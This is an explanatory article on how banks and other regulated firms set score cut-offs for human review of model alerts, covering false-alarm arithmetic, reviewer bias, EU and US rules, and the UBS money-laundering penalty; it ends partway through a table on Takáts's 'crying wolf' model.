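# Human review of borderline model outputs in regulated analytics: cut-offs, reviewer agreement and false alarms

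## How a model score becomes a case for a human reviewer

Human review of borderline model outputs lets institutions handle more cases than people could read. A statistical model scores every case, software settles the clear ones, and people decide the rest. Banks use this method to monitor transactions for money laundering, card issuers to screen purchases for fraud, insurers to check claims, and law firms to sort the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. The score is usually a number from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100, and a higher score means that the case is more likely to need action. The institution has to choose the cut-off score at which a person must review a case. If the cut-off is too low, reviewers spend most of the day on innocent customers, and if it is too high, cases that the institution had a duty to report go unopened.

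Money-laundering monitoring has the fullest public rules and figures of these fields. Money laundering means hiding the illegal origin of money. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totaling $5,000 or more involve money laundering.

### From score to report

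In an invented example, a café owner deposits cash six times in a fortnight, each time between $9,000 and $9,800. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report often keep their deposits just below that amount, which investigators call structuring. The bank's model gives the account a score of 0.08. If the score is calibrated, about 8 of every 100 cases with that score are reportable. The bank has set its software to flag scores of 0.05 or higher, so the account becomes an alert, a case that a person must review.

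FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice that estimates the hours institutions spend on SARs, divides the work into six stages. The first is running the monitoring system. In the second, a reviewer decides whether the alert points to a real risk or is a false positive. For the café, she might compare the deposits with the takings of earlier summers and with what the owner told the bank about the business. She closes the alert if they fit and escalates it if they do not. The third stage is gathering more information and building a case for the people who will decide whether to report. They review the case (stage four), then either document a decision not to report (stage five) or write and file the SAR (stage six). FinCEN adds that the stages do not always run in this order, since a decision maker may send a case back for more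 facts, and that institutions do not have to follow the scheme.

An alert does not by itself establish suspicion in the legal sense. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, gives the sale of a house, an inheritance or a gift as ordinary explanations for unusual account activity. The bank has 30 days to file a report (60 if it can identify no suspect), counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software flags it. A named person or a committee makes the final decision, which the manual calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The manual also advises banks to document decisions not to file, but on this point it defers to newer guidance from NCUA (2025), the credit-union regulator, and other regulators, which states that this documentation is not required.

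A model sometimes scores only the cases that fixed rules have already flagged. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) followed a European bank that first ran its transactions through 70 to 100 if-then rules. Only transactions that tripped a rule became alerts, and a machine-learning model then gave the alerts from the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100. In one of the two set-ups the bank tested, software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without an investigator seeing them, and a dedicated team checked what it had closed. This set-up cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. The remaining alerts went to investigators, who passed them on where needed to more advanced teams that could combine several alerts into one case.

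The model can filter the alerts that the rules raise, but it never scores a transaction that trips no rule, so better scoring cannot recover that transaction. One investigator told Gerlings and Constantiou that the main risk was having to reopen alerts in a later case investigation after the model had closed them.

### Two cut-offs and four outcomes

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives the general form of such a scheme, which uses two cut-offs. Cases below the lower cut-off stay unflagged, and nobody looks at them. A person decides the cases between the two cut-offs, known as the review band. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off as positive with no human involved. In money-laundering monitoring, by contrast, a case above the upper cut-off skips first review and goes straight to an investigator, who can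 still close it. A wrong high score therefore takes up some of the investigator's time, whereas in Muric and Minton's version it becomes a wrong decision that nobody corrects.

Wherever the lower cut-off lies, each case ends up in one of four cells.

| | Truly reportable | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Correct alert (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| Unflagged | Missed case (false negative) | Correctly left alone (true negative) |

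Reviewers then add their own errors. They can pass an innocent case upward, which is a false escalation, or close a reportable one, which is a missed case. Muric and Minton keep their formulas short by assuming perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated scores. Under those assumptions, the expected number of missed cases is the sum of all the scores below the lower cut-off. With real reviewers this sum is a minimum, because wrongly closed alerts add to the missed cases.

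The workable standard for a "truly reportable" case is whether a well-informed expert with the full facts would have reported it, though experts can differ. A bank does not have to prove a crime, and according to Gerlings and Constantiou, banks rarely learn what became of the SARs they file. Nobody has judged the unflagged cases, so a bank does not know how many reportable ones it has missed unless it checks.

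Other fields also pass cases from a model to a reviewer, but the outcomes differ. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online card fraud detection, where the model settles most of the thousands of purchases that arrive each day and analysts see only the hardest few, perhaps 5%. If the shop declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so false alarms go undetected. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and payees with official lists. Screening tools count as models in regulatory language, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary. Their scores typically measure how similar two names are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. The reviewer uses birth dates, addresses and nationalities to decide whether they do, and a confirmed match means a blocked payment.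 In legal document review, the model ranks documents by likely relevance to a lawsuit, and reviewers read those above a cut-off. A more senior lawyer rules on the doubtful ones, such as a letter to a client's lawyers that the client may have a right to keep private. A missed case in this setting is a relevant document that never reaches the other side.

### An invented month

Suppose a bank's model scores 100,000 cases in a month, and 500 of them are truly reportable. These figures are invented because a real bank can't know how many of the cases it never opened were reportable.

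| Score | Cases | Truly reportable | Share reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 90,000 | 45 | 0.05% |
| 1 to 5% | 7,000 | 105 | 1.5% |
| 5 to 20% | 2,500 | 175 | 7% |
| Above 20% | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| All | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

The last column shows the prevalence, the share of cases in each set that are truly reportable. In every row, the prevalence falls within the range of the scores, as it should if the scores are calibrated.

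If the lower cut-off is 5% and the upper one is 20%, first reviewers get the 2,500 cases in the review band and investigators get the top 500 directly, for a total of 3,000 alerts. Of these, 350 are truly reportable and 2,650 are false alarms. Another 150 reportable cases score below the lower cut-off, so nobody reviews them.

Three ratios with different denominators describe this result. Precision is the share of alerts that are reportable (350 of 3,000, or 11.7%). Sensitivity, which lawyers and computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of reportable cases that the model flags (350 of 500, or 70%). Specificity is the share of non-reportable cases that the model does not flag (96,850 of 99,500, or 97.3%). All three describe only the model's flagging, before any reviewer has closed or escalated a case.

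Now lower the cut-off to 1%.

| Lower cut-off | Alerts | Reportable, flagged | False alarms | Reportable, unflagged | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 350 | 2,650 | 150 | 11.7% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 455 | 9,545 | 45 | 4.6% | 91% | 90.4% |

The change adds 7,000 reviews and finds 105 more reportable cases, or about 67 reviews for each. A manager who looked only at the new average of 22 alerts per reportable case would badly underestimate the work needed to find each additional one. The figure of 67 is itself an average over a wide range. With calibrated scores, the number of reviews needed to find one reportable case is one divided by the score, so it takes 20 reviews at a score of 0.05 and 100 at 0.01. Among the 90,000 cases scoring below 0.01, it would take 2,000.

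The second set-up takes much more staff time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) converts alerts into analyst hours using an explicitly hypothetical assumption of 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. On that assumption, the first set-up needs 1,000 hours a month and the second about 3,330. The extra 7,000 reviews take about 390 working days for 105 cases. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Staffing alone cannot decide the matter, because the FFIEC procedures for examiners state that a bank should not tailor its alert volume solely to its existing staff.

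Lowering the cut-off also makes reportable cases a smaller share of the reviewer's work. With the cut-off at 5%, a first reviewer finds a reportable case in about one of every 14 alerts in the review band. At 1%, the band holds 9,500 cases, of which 280, or about one in 34, are reportable.

### Why a good model still produces mostly false alarms

With the cut-off at 5%, 88% of the invented alerts are false alarms. Even so, the model ranks cases well. When one reportable and one innocent case are picked at random, the reportable one has the higher score about 93 times in 100, counting a tie (two cases in the same row of the table) as half.

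What produces the false alarms is the size of the innocent group. Innocent cases outnumber reportable ones by 199 to 1. The model wrongly flags only 2.7% of them, but 2.7% of 99,500 is 2,650, and 70% of 500 is just 350. Written out, the relation is an application of Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the invented figures this is 0.0035 ÷ (0.0035 + 0.0265), or 11.7%. The calculation may be easier to follow in odds. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a case is reportable are 1 to 199. The model flags a reportable case about 26 times as often as one that isn't (70% against 2.7%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 26, to about 1 to 7.6. Even after this large increase, the alert is more likely to be false than true.

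Precision is low here because reportable cases are rare. If 5,000 of the 100,000 cases were reportable instead of 500, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would raise 3,500 correct alerts and about 2,530 false alarms. Precision would rise from 11.7% to 58%. Precision figures from two banks, or from a bank and a law firm, are therefore a poor guide to whose model is better unless the prevalence is similar. At the original prevalence, a bank that wanted half its alerts to be correct while still catching 70% of reportable cases could raise only 350 false alarms, so its specificity would have to rise from 97.3% to about 99.65%.

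Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is misleading here. With the 5% cut-off, the model gets about 97.2% of cases right. Software that never flagged anyone would get about 99.5% right, but it would miss everyone who should be flagged.

The term "false positive rate" has two meanings. The money-laundering literature often reports a rate of 95 to 98%, as *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) does for rule-based systems, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) allows for more than 98%. These figures are the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision. In statistics, the term usually means the share of innocent cases that get flagged, or one minus specificity. For the invented month, the share of alerts that are false is 88% and the share of innocent cases flagged is 2.7%, so using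 one in a formula meant for the other gives a wrong result.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* describes a second model that re-scores the alerts produced by a bank's rules. It reports that, on real banking data, such a model could remove 80% of the false positives and keep over 90% of the true ones. This is a strong result, but most of the alerts that reach reviewers could still be false. If 95 of 100 alerts are false, 19 false alarms remain beside 4 or 5 correct alerts, so about 81% of what reviewers see is false. If 98 of the 100 are false, the figure is about 92%. Up to a tenth of the true alerts would also be missed.

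## What the rules require of cut-offs and of the people who review

US and EU rules cover which decisions a person must make, how a bank should test its model, and what it has to report and write down, but they don't specify whether the invented bank should set its lower cut-off at 5% or at 1%. EU law is more detailed on who decides, while US guidance is more detailed on testing.

### Decisions that a person must make

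Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. When all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or a law authorizes it and provides safeguards. The customer does not have to object first. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

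A score can itself count as the decision, even when another company acts on it, under the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes it to lenders. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The law firm TLT, in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, attributes this to the fact that the lender rejected applications "in almost all cases" where the score was poor. The Court also reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant.

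The Court gave no percentage for "almost all", and it relied on the referring German court's description of the lender's conduct. Its reasoning can still be applied to the invented month, though a loan refusal is different from a money-laundering alert. In the review band, only 175 of 2,500 alerts are reportable, so competent first reviewers would close about 93% of them. A flag that reviewers dismiss so often does not determine what happens to the customer. The position could be different above the upper cut-off. If the bank's software proposed freezing every account that scored over 20%, and investigators approved nearly every freeze, the score would have the same role as SCHUFA's, and the investigators' sign-off might not change that.

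Banks in the EU will also be subject to an anti-money-laundering rule from July 10, 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624*. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, allows decisions that come from automated processes or AI systems under certain conditions. The systems may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and what they do. Customers may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion. There must also be "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of due diligence.

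The table applies the two articles to steps that software might take alone. The GDPR column is an interpretation, because the SCHUFA case was about credit.

| Automated step | GDPR Article 22 | Article 76(5), from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a case unflagged | Unlikely to apply, since nothing happens to the customer | Not on the list |
| Closing a low-scoring alert | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason | Not on the list |
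| Moving a customer to stricter or lighter checks | Depends on the effect on the customer | A person must intervene |
| Refusing a one-off transaction | Likely to apply | A person must intervene |
| Ending the customer relationship | Likely to apply | A person must intervene |

Both articles protect customers against wrongful treatment. Neither requires anyone to review a case below the lower cut-off, so they don't help find missed cases. The set-up that Gerlings and Constantiou observed, in which software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, seems to remain possible under Article 76, as long as closing an alert does not also reduce the checks on the customer. The bank would still have to meet the regulation's separate duties to monitor its customers.

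Article 76 does not define "meaningful", but it states that the purpose of the intervention is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. That is a more demanding test than the one in the GDPR, where the argument is usually about whether a person took part at all. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who has no authority to depart from it, can hardly ensure accuracy. Because a job title does not show whether a reviewer corrects the model's errors, a bank that wanted to prove compliance would need records of how often its reviewers changed the outcome and whether they were right to.

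The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is more specific about what a human overseer must be able to do, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

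Most models that send cases to reviewers in a bank's monitoring department fall outside Article 14. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so a card issuer's fraud model is not high-risk on that ground. Money-laundering monitoring hardly depends on this exception, because it does not assess whether someone will repay a loan, and the annex has no separate entry for a bank's own monitoring. A bank that reuses the monitoring score in lending decisions could make the model high-risk. For insurers, the list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims checking.

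The duties are not yet in force, even for a credit score. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

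The same law rewrote the AI literacy duty, which applies regardless of a system's risk class. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them, taking into account their training and the context of use. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A bank whose monitoring tool counts as AI must therefore do something to prepare its reviewers to work with it.

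### How a bank should test its model

US bank regulators revised their guidance on models on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws that agency's versions of both, along with a handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The general principles now cover money-laundering models, which no longer have a separate statement.

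SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They add in a footnote that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticize a bank merely because its validation departs from the guidance, but could criticize it for breaching a duty to report activity that it overlooked because of weak validation.

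The guidance applies only to the parts of a monitoring system that meet its definition of a model. That definition covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories and excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. If the bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study were American, its machine-learning score would count as a model, but many of its if-then rules probably would not. A rule whose dollar limit was set by statistical analysis is harder to classify. Testing only what the guidance covers would be a mistake for a bank with this design, because the score is applied only to what the rules flag. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so the bank's own governance has to cover a language model that reviews alerts. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems.

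The part of SR 26-2 most relevant to choosing cut-offs is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. The bank, not the agencies, sets the performance thresholds. If errors persist beyond those thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Outcomes analysis is straightforward for a loan model because the bank learns whether the borrower repays or defaults. A bank seldom gets such feedback on its SARs, so in practice the outcome of an alert is what a reviewer or investigator decided about it, and any mistakes they make carry over into the test of the model. Suppose that first reviewers in the invented month wrongly close 35 of the 175 reportable cases in the review band, and that everyone else decides correctly. The bank will then record 315 correct alerts out of 3,000 instead of 350, and will calculate the model's precision as 10.5%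 instead of 11.7%. If the bank then retrains the model on those records, the model will give lower scores to cases like the 35.

According to SR 26-2, where a model's design relies substantially on expert judgment, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate how good that judgment was. That description fits a cut-off that compliance staff chose from experience. But the passage is about the design of models, and the guidance contains no method for testing the people who decide alerts. The case for testing them is at least as strong, because the bank checks everything else against their decisions.

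Other principles in the guidance also bear on a review process:

- Critics of the model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A monitoring team that grades its own cut-offs lacks the independence.
- Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that has to start earlier should consider controls such as limits on what the model may do.
- Monitoring continues afterwards, because new products, customers or market conditions can make a good model worse.
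- Models bought from a vendor need validation too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.
- A sound model becomes risky when people misapply it. Treating a name-similarity score of 0.9 in sanctions screening as a 90% probability of a match would be a case of this.

Regulators seem to differ on how well these principles suit anti-money-laundering work. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued with a proposed rule ten days before SR 26-2, says the bureau shares the industry's concerns about applying them to such programs and plans to work with the bank regulators on the matter. SR 26-2 nevertheless does not exempt anti-money-laundering models.

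### What a bank must report and record

The filing deadline for a SAR does not limit how long an alert may wait for its first review. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators, including the NCUA, answered four questions about SARs that affect what reviewers do once they begin. The answers corrected mistaken beliefs about the law that had made reviews longer and more frequent, but did not change the law itself.

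One answer applies directly to the café owner with six cash deposits just under $10,000. A bank does not have to file a report just because transactions are near that amount. It must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the currency report. The deposits are a fair reason for an alert, and a footnote allows banks to use suitably tailored automated monitoring, but a reviewer needs some evidence of that intent before the case becomes reportable. The same standard applies to experts who label cases for testing reviewers. If they mark every run of deposits near $10,000 as reportable, they will wrongly penalize reviewers who look for evidence of intent.

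Two of the answers concern what happens after a bank files a SAR. In 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to read this as a duty to review the customer again after each filing. The agencies now state that no such duty exists. A bank may rely on its ordinary controls if they are reasonably designed to identify and report continued activity. A bank that prefers the old cycle files its follow-up report within 150 days of first detecting the activity. Dropping the separate reviews would free staff for new alerts, including some that a lower cut-off would add.

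Under the remaining answer, banks do not have to document decisions not to file. FinCEN had encouraged them to do so, and banks complained that examiners' expectations had grown. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible, acknowledged the complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

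This relief makes it harder to judge how good the reviewers are. When two of them disagree about an alert, their written reasons show whether one overlooked a fact, which better access to records might fix, or whether they understand the standard differently, which more training might fix. A bank that keeps no reasons sees only that one closed the alert and the other escalated it. A sentence or two per closed alert takes little effort to write and is worth keeping, although the law does not require it.

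FinCEN's rule proposal of April 7, 2026 would have regulators judge the design of a bank's program separately from its day-to-day operation. If a bank has designed its program properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Banks would have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, which would support a lower cut-off for riskier groups. Independent testers would use objective criteria and could not replace the bank's judgment with their own. When deciding whether to take enforcement action, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the program's effectiveness.

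The proposal was not yet law in late 2026. The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the NCUA proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. On October 26, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them all as proposals, and no final version appears to have been issued by early December. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a separate FinCEN proposal about identifying the owners of corporate customers.

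### Why the bank has to choose its own error rate

None of the duties described here specifies a maximum share of missed cases, a minimum precision or a minimum for Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of how far two reviewers agree beyond chance. The numbers in these texts are sums of money, asset sizes and dates. In a one-page summary of the proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) concedes that existing program rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness". The standards it describes for the new rule are qualitative, such as "risk-based" and "reasonably designed".

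There are decent reasons for leaving the numbers out. Precision depends so heavily on prevalence that whether a bank met a legal minimum would depend mostly on what kind of customers it has. A precision minimum would also reward banks for raising the lower cut-off and leaving more reportable cases unseen. A sensitivity minimum would regulate the right measure, but nobody could verify that a bank met it without reviewing many unflagged cases.

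The drawback is that the bank cannot be sure in advance that regulators will accept its choice. A US bank must report what it has "reason to suspect", and no official text defines that phrase as a probability. With the lower cut-off at 5%, the invented bank does not review a customer with a calibrated score of 0.04, although its own system has recorded a 1-in-25 chance that the case is reportable. Whether that is a sensible use of staff or a failure of the program depends on the reasons the bank can give. It would need to show how many reportable cases it expected to miss at 5%, how it checked that estimate, and why it judged the 7,000 extra reviews at 1% not worthwhile. The size of the existing review team would be a weak reason, because US authorities penalized U.S. Bank in 2018 for capping its alerts to fit the staff it had.

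## What false alarms and missed cases cost, and why reviewers escalate when in doubt

The invented bank has to weigh the consequences of a missed case against those of a false alarm to justify leaving the 7,000 cases between 1% and 5% unopened. The comparison is awkward because they affect different people.

| Error | What it costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm closed at first review | Reviewer's time | Bank |
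| False escalation | Investigator's time, a delayed payment, perhaps a needless report or a closed account | Bank and customer |
| Missed case that stays hidden | Crime that continues | Victims and the public |
| Missed case that a regulator finds | Penalties, late reports, a review of old transactions | Bank |

### False alarms: staff time, delays and closed accounts

At 20 minutes per alert, the 2,650 false alarms take up about 880 of the 1,000 hours that the invented bank spends on alerts each month. Real figures are scarce, but the Bank Policy Institute, the trade association for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. According to its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, these banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance, and in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts. That is at most $150 per alert, since the money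 also paid for customer checks and 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions. Sanctions screening, which occupied over 915 people, had an even higher share of false alarms, with a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

Customers also face delays. A UK firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the authorities for consent to go ahead, and it holds the payment until they answer. Decisions take 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary of the official figures. The delay is a nuisance for most people and can be serious for someone buying a house or paying wages. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* reports 57,666 requests that year. They led to 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints, which kept a record £382.6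 million from suspected criminals. Even if each order came from a separate request, more than 96% of the requests ended without one.

A bank that keeps getting alerts about a customer may decide the account is not worth the trouble and close it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of innocent customers who lose accounts this way. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists "debanked" customers among the costs of US reporting law but gives no number. Customers who face extra scrutiny are easier to count. The banks in the 2018 survey rated about 2.36 million customers high-risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of them, and 0.3% drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. US banks are not allowed to tell a customer about a SAR, so a customer reported by mistake gets no chance to explain.

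These burdens may also fall unevenly. Monitoring systems commonly look for transfers to high-risk countries, so a customer who supports relatives in such a country will trip that rule even if the money is legitimate. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented bank's innocent cases involve customers like this, and that the model flags 8% of them. That accounts for 800 of the 2,650 false alarms. The model flags about 2.1% of the other 89,500 innocent cases, so these customers face a false alarm almost four times as often, a difference that the bank's overall precision would not show.

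The bank can find out whether the model is causing the gap by checking its calibration within each group. In the review band, 7% of cases are reportable overall. If the figure for these customers were 3%, their scores would overstate the risk and the bank could recalibrate them. If their scores are accurate, the gap comes from a real difference in risk, and recalibration will not remove it. The bank then has to decide how much inconvenience to impose on innocent members of a riskier group. Better information about them, such as a record of regular family transfers, could reduce the burden without raising the cut-off.

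### Missed cases: the UBS penalty

Missed cases can cost a firm large fines. In 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, $125 million, the largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer under US anti-money-laundering law. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. FinCEN had already fined it $14.5 million in 2018, partly for the same monitoring gap. The firm said then that it expected to have a new monitoring system by mid-2019, but it didn't launch one until March 2021.

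Even then, UBS had connected the system to an incomplete data feed. UBS later found in a one-month sample that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires had never reached the system, and that roughly another 12% lacked some information about the other party. Some wires were missing because a payments team had changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". No cut-off could have caught the wires that never reached the system.

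Other cases did trigger alerts, but reviewers closed them. UBS's records listed one customer as a professor teaching in the United States, but he had moved to Russia and received more than $2 million from a Russian account. Two of the transfers triggered alerts. Reviewers closed both without further investigation because public sources linked him to a Russian university, although this contradicted the firm's own records. UBS filed a SAR in July 2022, after a wider review of its Russian business.

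Late reports are also less useful to investigators. In 2021 the Mexican government issued an arrest warrant for another UBS customer, whom it accused of laundering money for a criminal network. UBS reported his activity, more than $57 million over four years, in August 2024, about three years after the warrant.

Of the $125 million, FinCEN is crediting $48 million that UBS agreed to pay to three other regulators. Another $62 million goes to the Treasury. FinCEN may waive the last $15 million if UBS spends that much on reviewing its program and making the improvements that follow. UBS must also pay an independent consultant to re-examine the old wires (a lookback). The consultant has 180 days to report. UBS then has 90 days to file the SARs that the consultant calls for, and is entitled to one 60-day extension. Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML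 Case* cites the Securities and Exchange Commission as saying that an earlier review had already produced late reports on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $250 million.

A lookback can take far more work than the bank originally avoided. If a regulator made the invented bank re-examine one year of its cases scored between 1% and 5%, reviewers would have to open 84,000 files. At 20 minutes each, that is 28,000 hours, more than two years of the bank's normal alert work, and the bank might have six months to do it.

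The UBS case is still a poor guide to the risk of choosing a sensible lower cut-off. FinCEN can impose these penalties only for willful violations, which in civil cases include reckless disregard and willful blindness. UBS had promised to fix a known fault, missed its own deadline and kept the delay from FinCEN. A bank that misjudges one alert, or leaves a 4% case unopened for reasons it has tested and written down, is in a very different position.

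### Why doubtful cases go upward

Compliance staff have reason to fear a missed case more than a false alarm. For each suspicious activity report (SAR) that a firm willfully fails to file, FinCEN may fine it the amount of the transaction, capped at $286,184, or $71,545 if that is more. US law has no equivalent fine for an honest but needless SAR. If a SAR costs the bank $200 in staff time, an invented figure, filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a $71,545 fine is above about 1 in 360.

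Supervision can add to the pressure to escalate. *Testimony of Greg Baer* presented the industry's complaint to the US Senate in 2018: bank examiners, not the police, grade large banks, and they focus on what they can count, including alerts and suspicious activity reports (SARs). Critics call the result "defensive filing", which JD Supra's *Regulators Spar Over BSA Reporting Thresholds and Regulatory Review for FinCEN* describes as costly for banks and sometimes of little use to the police.

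Regulators sometimes punish firms for needless reports, though such cases appear to be rare. The German financial regulator, BaFin, sanctioned a payment firm in March 2025 and cited the "unsubstantiated" reports that the firm regularly filed as evidence against it, according to White & Case's *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports*.

The individual reviewer faces the same imbalance. If she closes an alert and the customer later turns up in a criminal case, the file shows that she closed it, but if she escalates an innocent customer, the case is forgotten once an investigator closes it some days later.

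To see how this affects the caseload in the invented month, suppose the people who decide the 3,000 alerts start with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and fear of blame raises their sensitivity to 90% but lowers their specificity to 80%. For simplicity, the same rates apply to first reviewers and to the investigators who take the top 500 cases directly.

| | Before | After fear of blame |
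|---|---|---|
| Reportable cases escalated | 280 | 315 |
| Innocent cases escalated | about 132 | 530 |
| Precision of escalations | 68% | 37% |
| Reportable cases wrongly closed | 70 | 35 |
| Reportable cases never flagged | 150 | 150 |

The nervous reviewers catch 35 more reportable cases and escalate about 398 more cases that are not reportable, roughly 11 extra false escalations for each extra true case. That might be worthwhile if a missed case does enough harm, but the people who receive the escalations now have about 845 cases instead of 412. If the bank does not hire more of them, each case gets about half as much time, and they may wrongly close some of the extra 35. The extra escalations also don't catch any of the 150 reportable cases below the lower cut-off.

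### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The same behavior by banks can weaken the whole reporting system. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) developed the first formal economic model of the problem, with a bank, a government and a single transaction that is either money laundering or legal.

The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government learns from the report only that the bank is suspicious, not how suspicious or why. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and its effort equals the probability that it discovers the truth. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, but never for reporting a legal transaction.

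A bank that has seen its signal reports when

cost of a report < probability of laundering × probability that the government proves it × fine

With a moderate fine, the bank reports only suspicious transactions. As the fine rises, the expected fine for not reporting eventually exceeds the cost of a report even for transactions that look innocent, so the bank reports everything.

The government also weighs costs and benefits when choosing how much effort to put into an investigation. In the model, the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, so the best effort is proportional to the probability of laundering. In this worked example, the two are equal, so a report with a 68% chance of being laundering has a 68% chance of being solved. The example treats the 3,000 alerts of the invented month as the transactions, the reportable ones as laundering, and the reviewers' opinions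 as the bank's signal.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Share that is laundering | Expected prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that calm reviewers find suspicious | 412 | 68% | 192 |
| Cases that nervous reviewers escalate | 845 | 37% | 118 |
| Every alert | 3,000 | 11.7% | 41 |
| Nothing | 0 | – | 41 |

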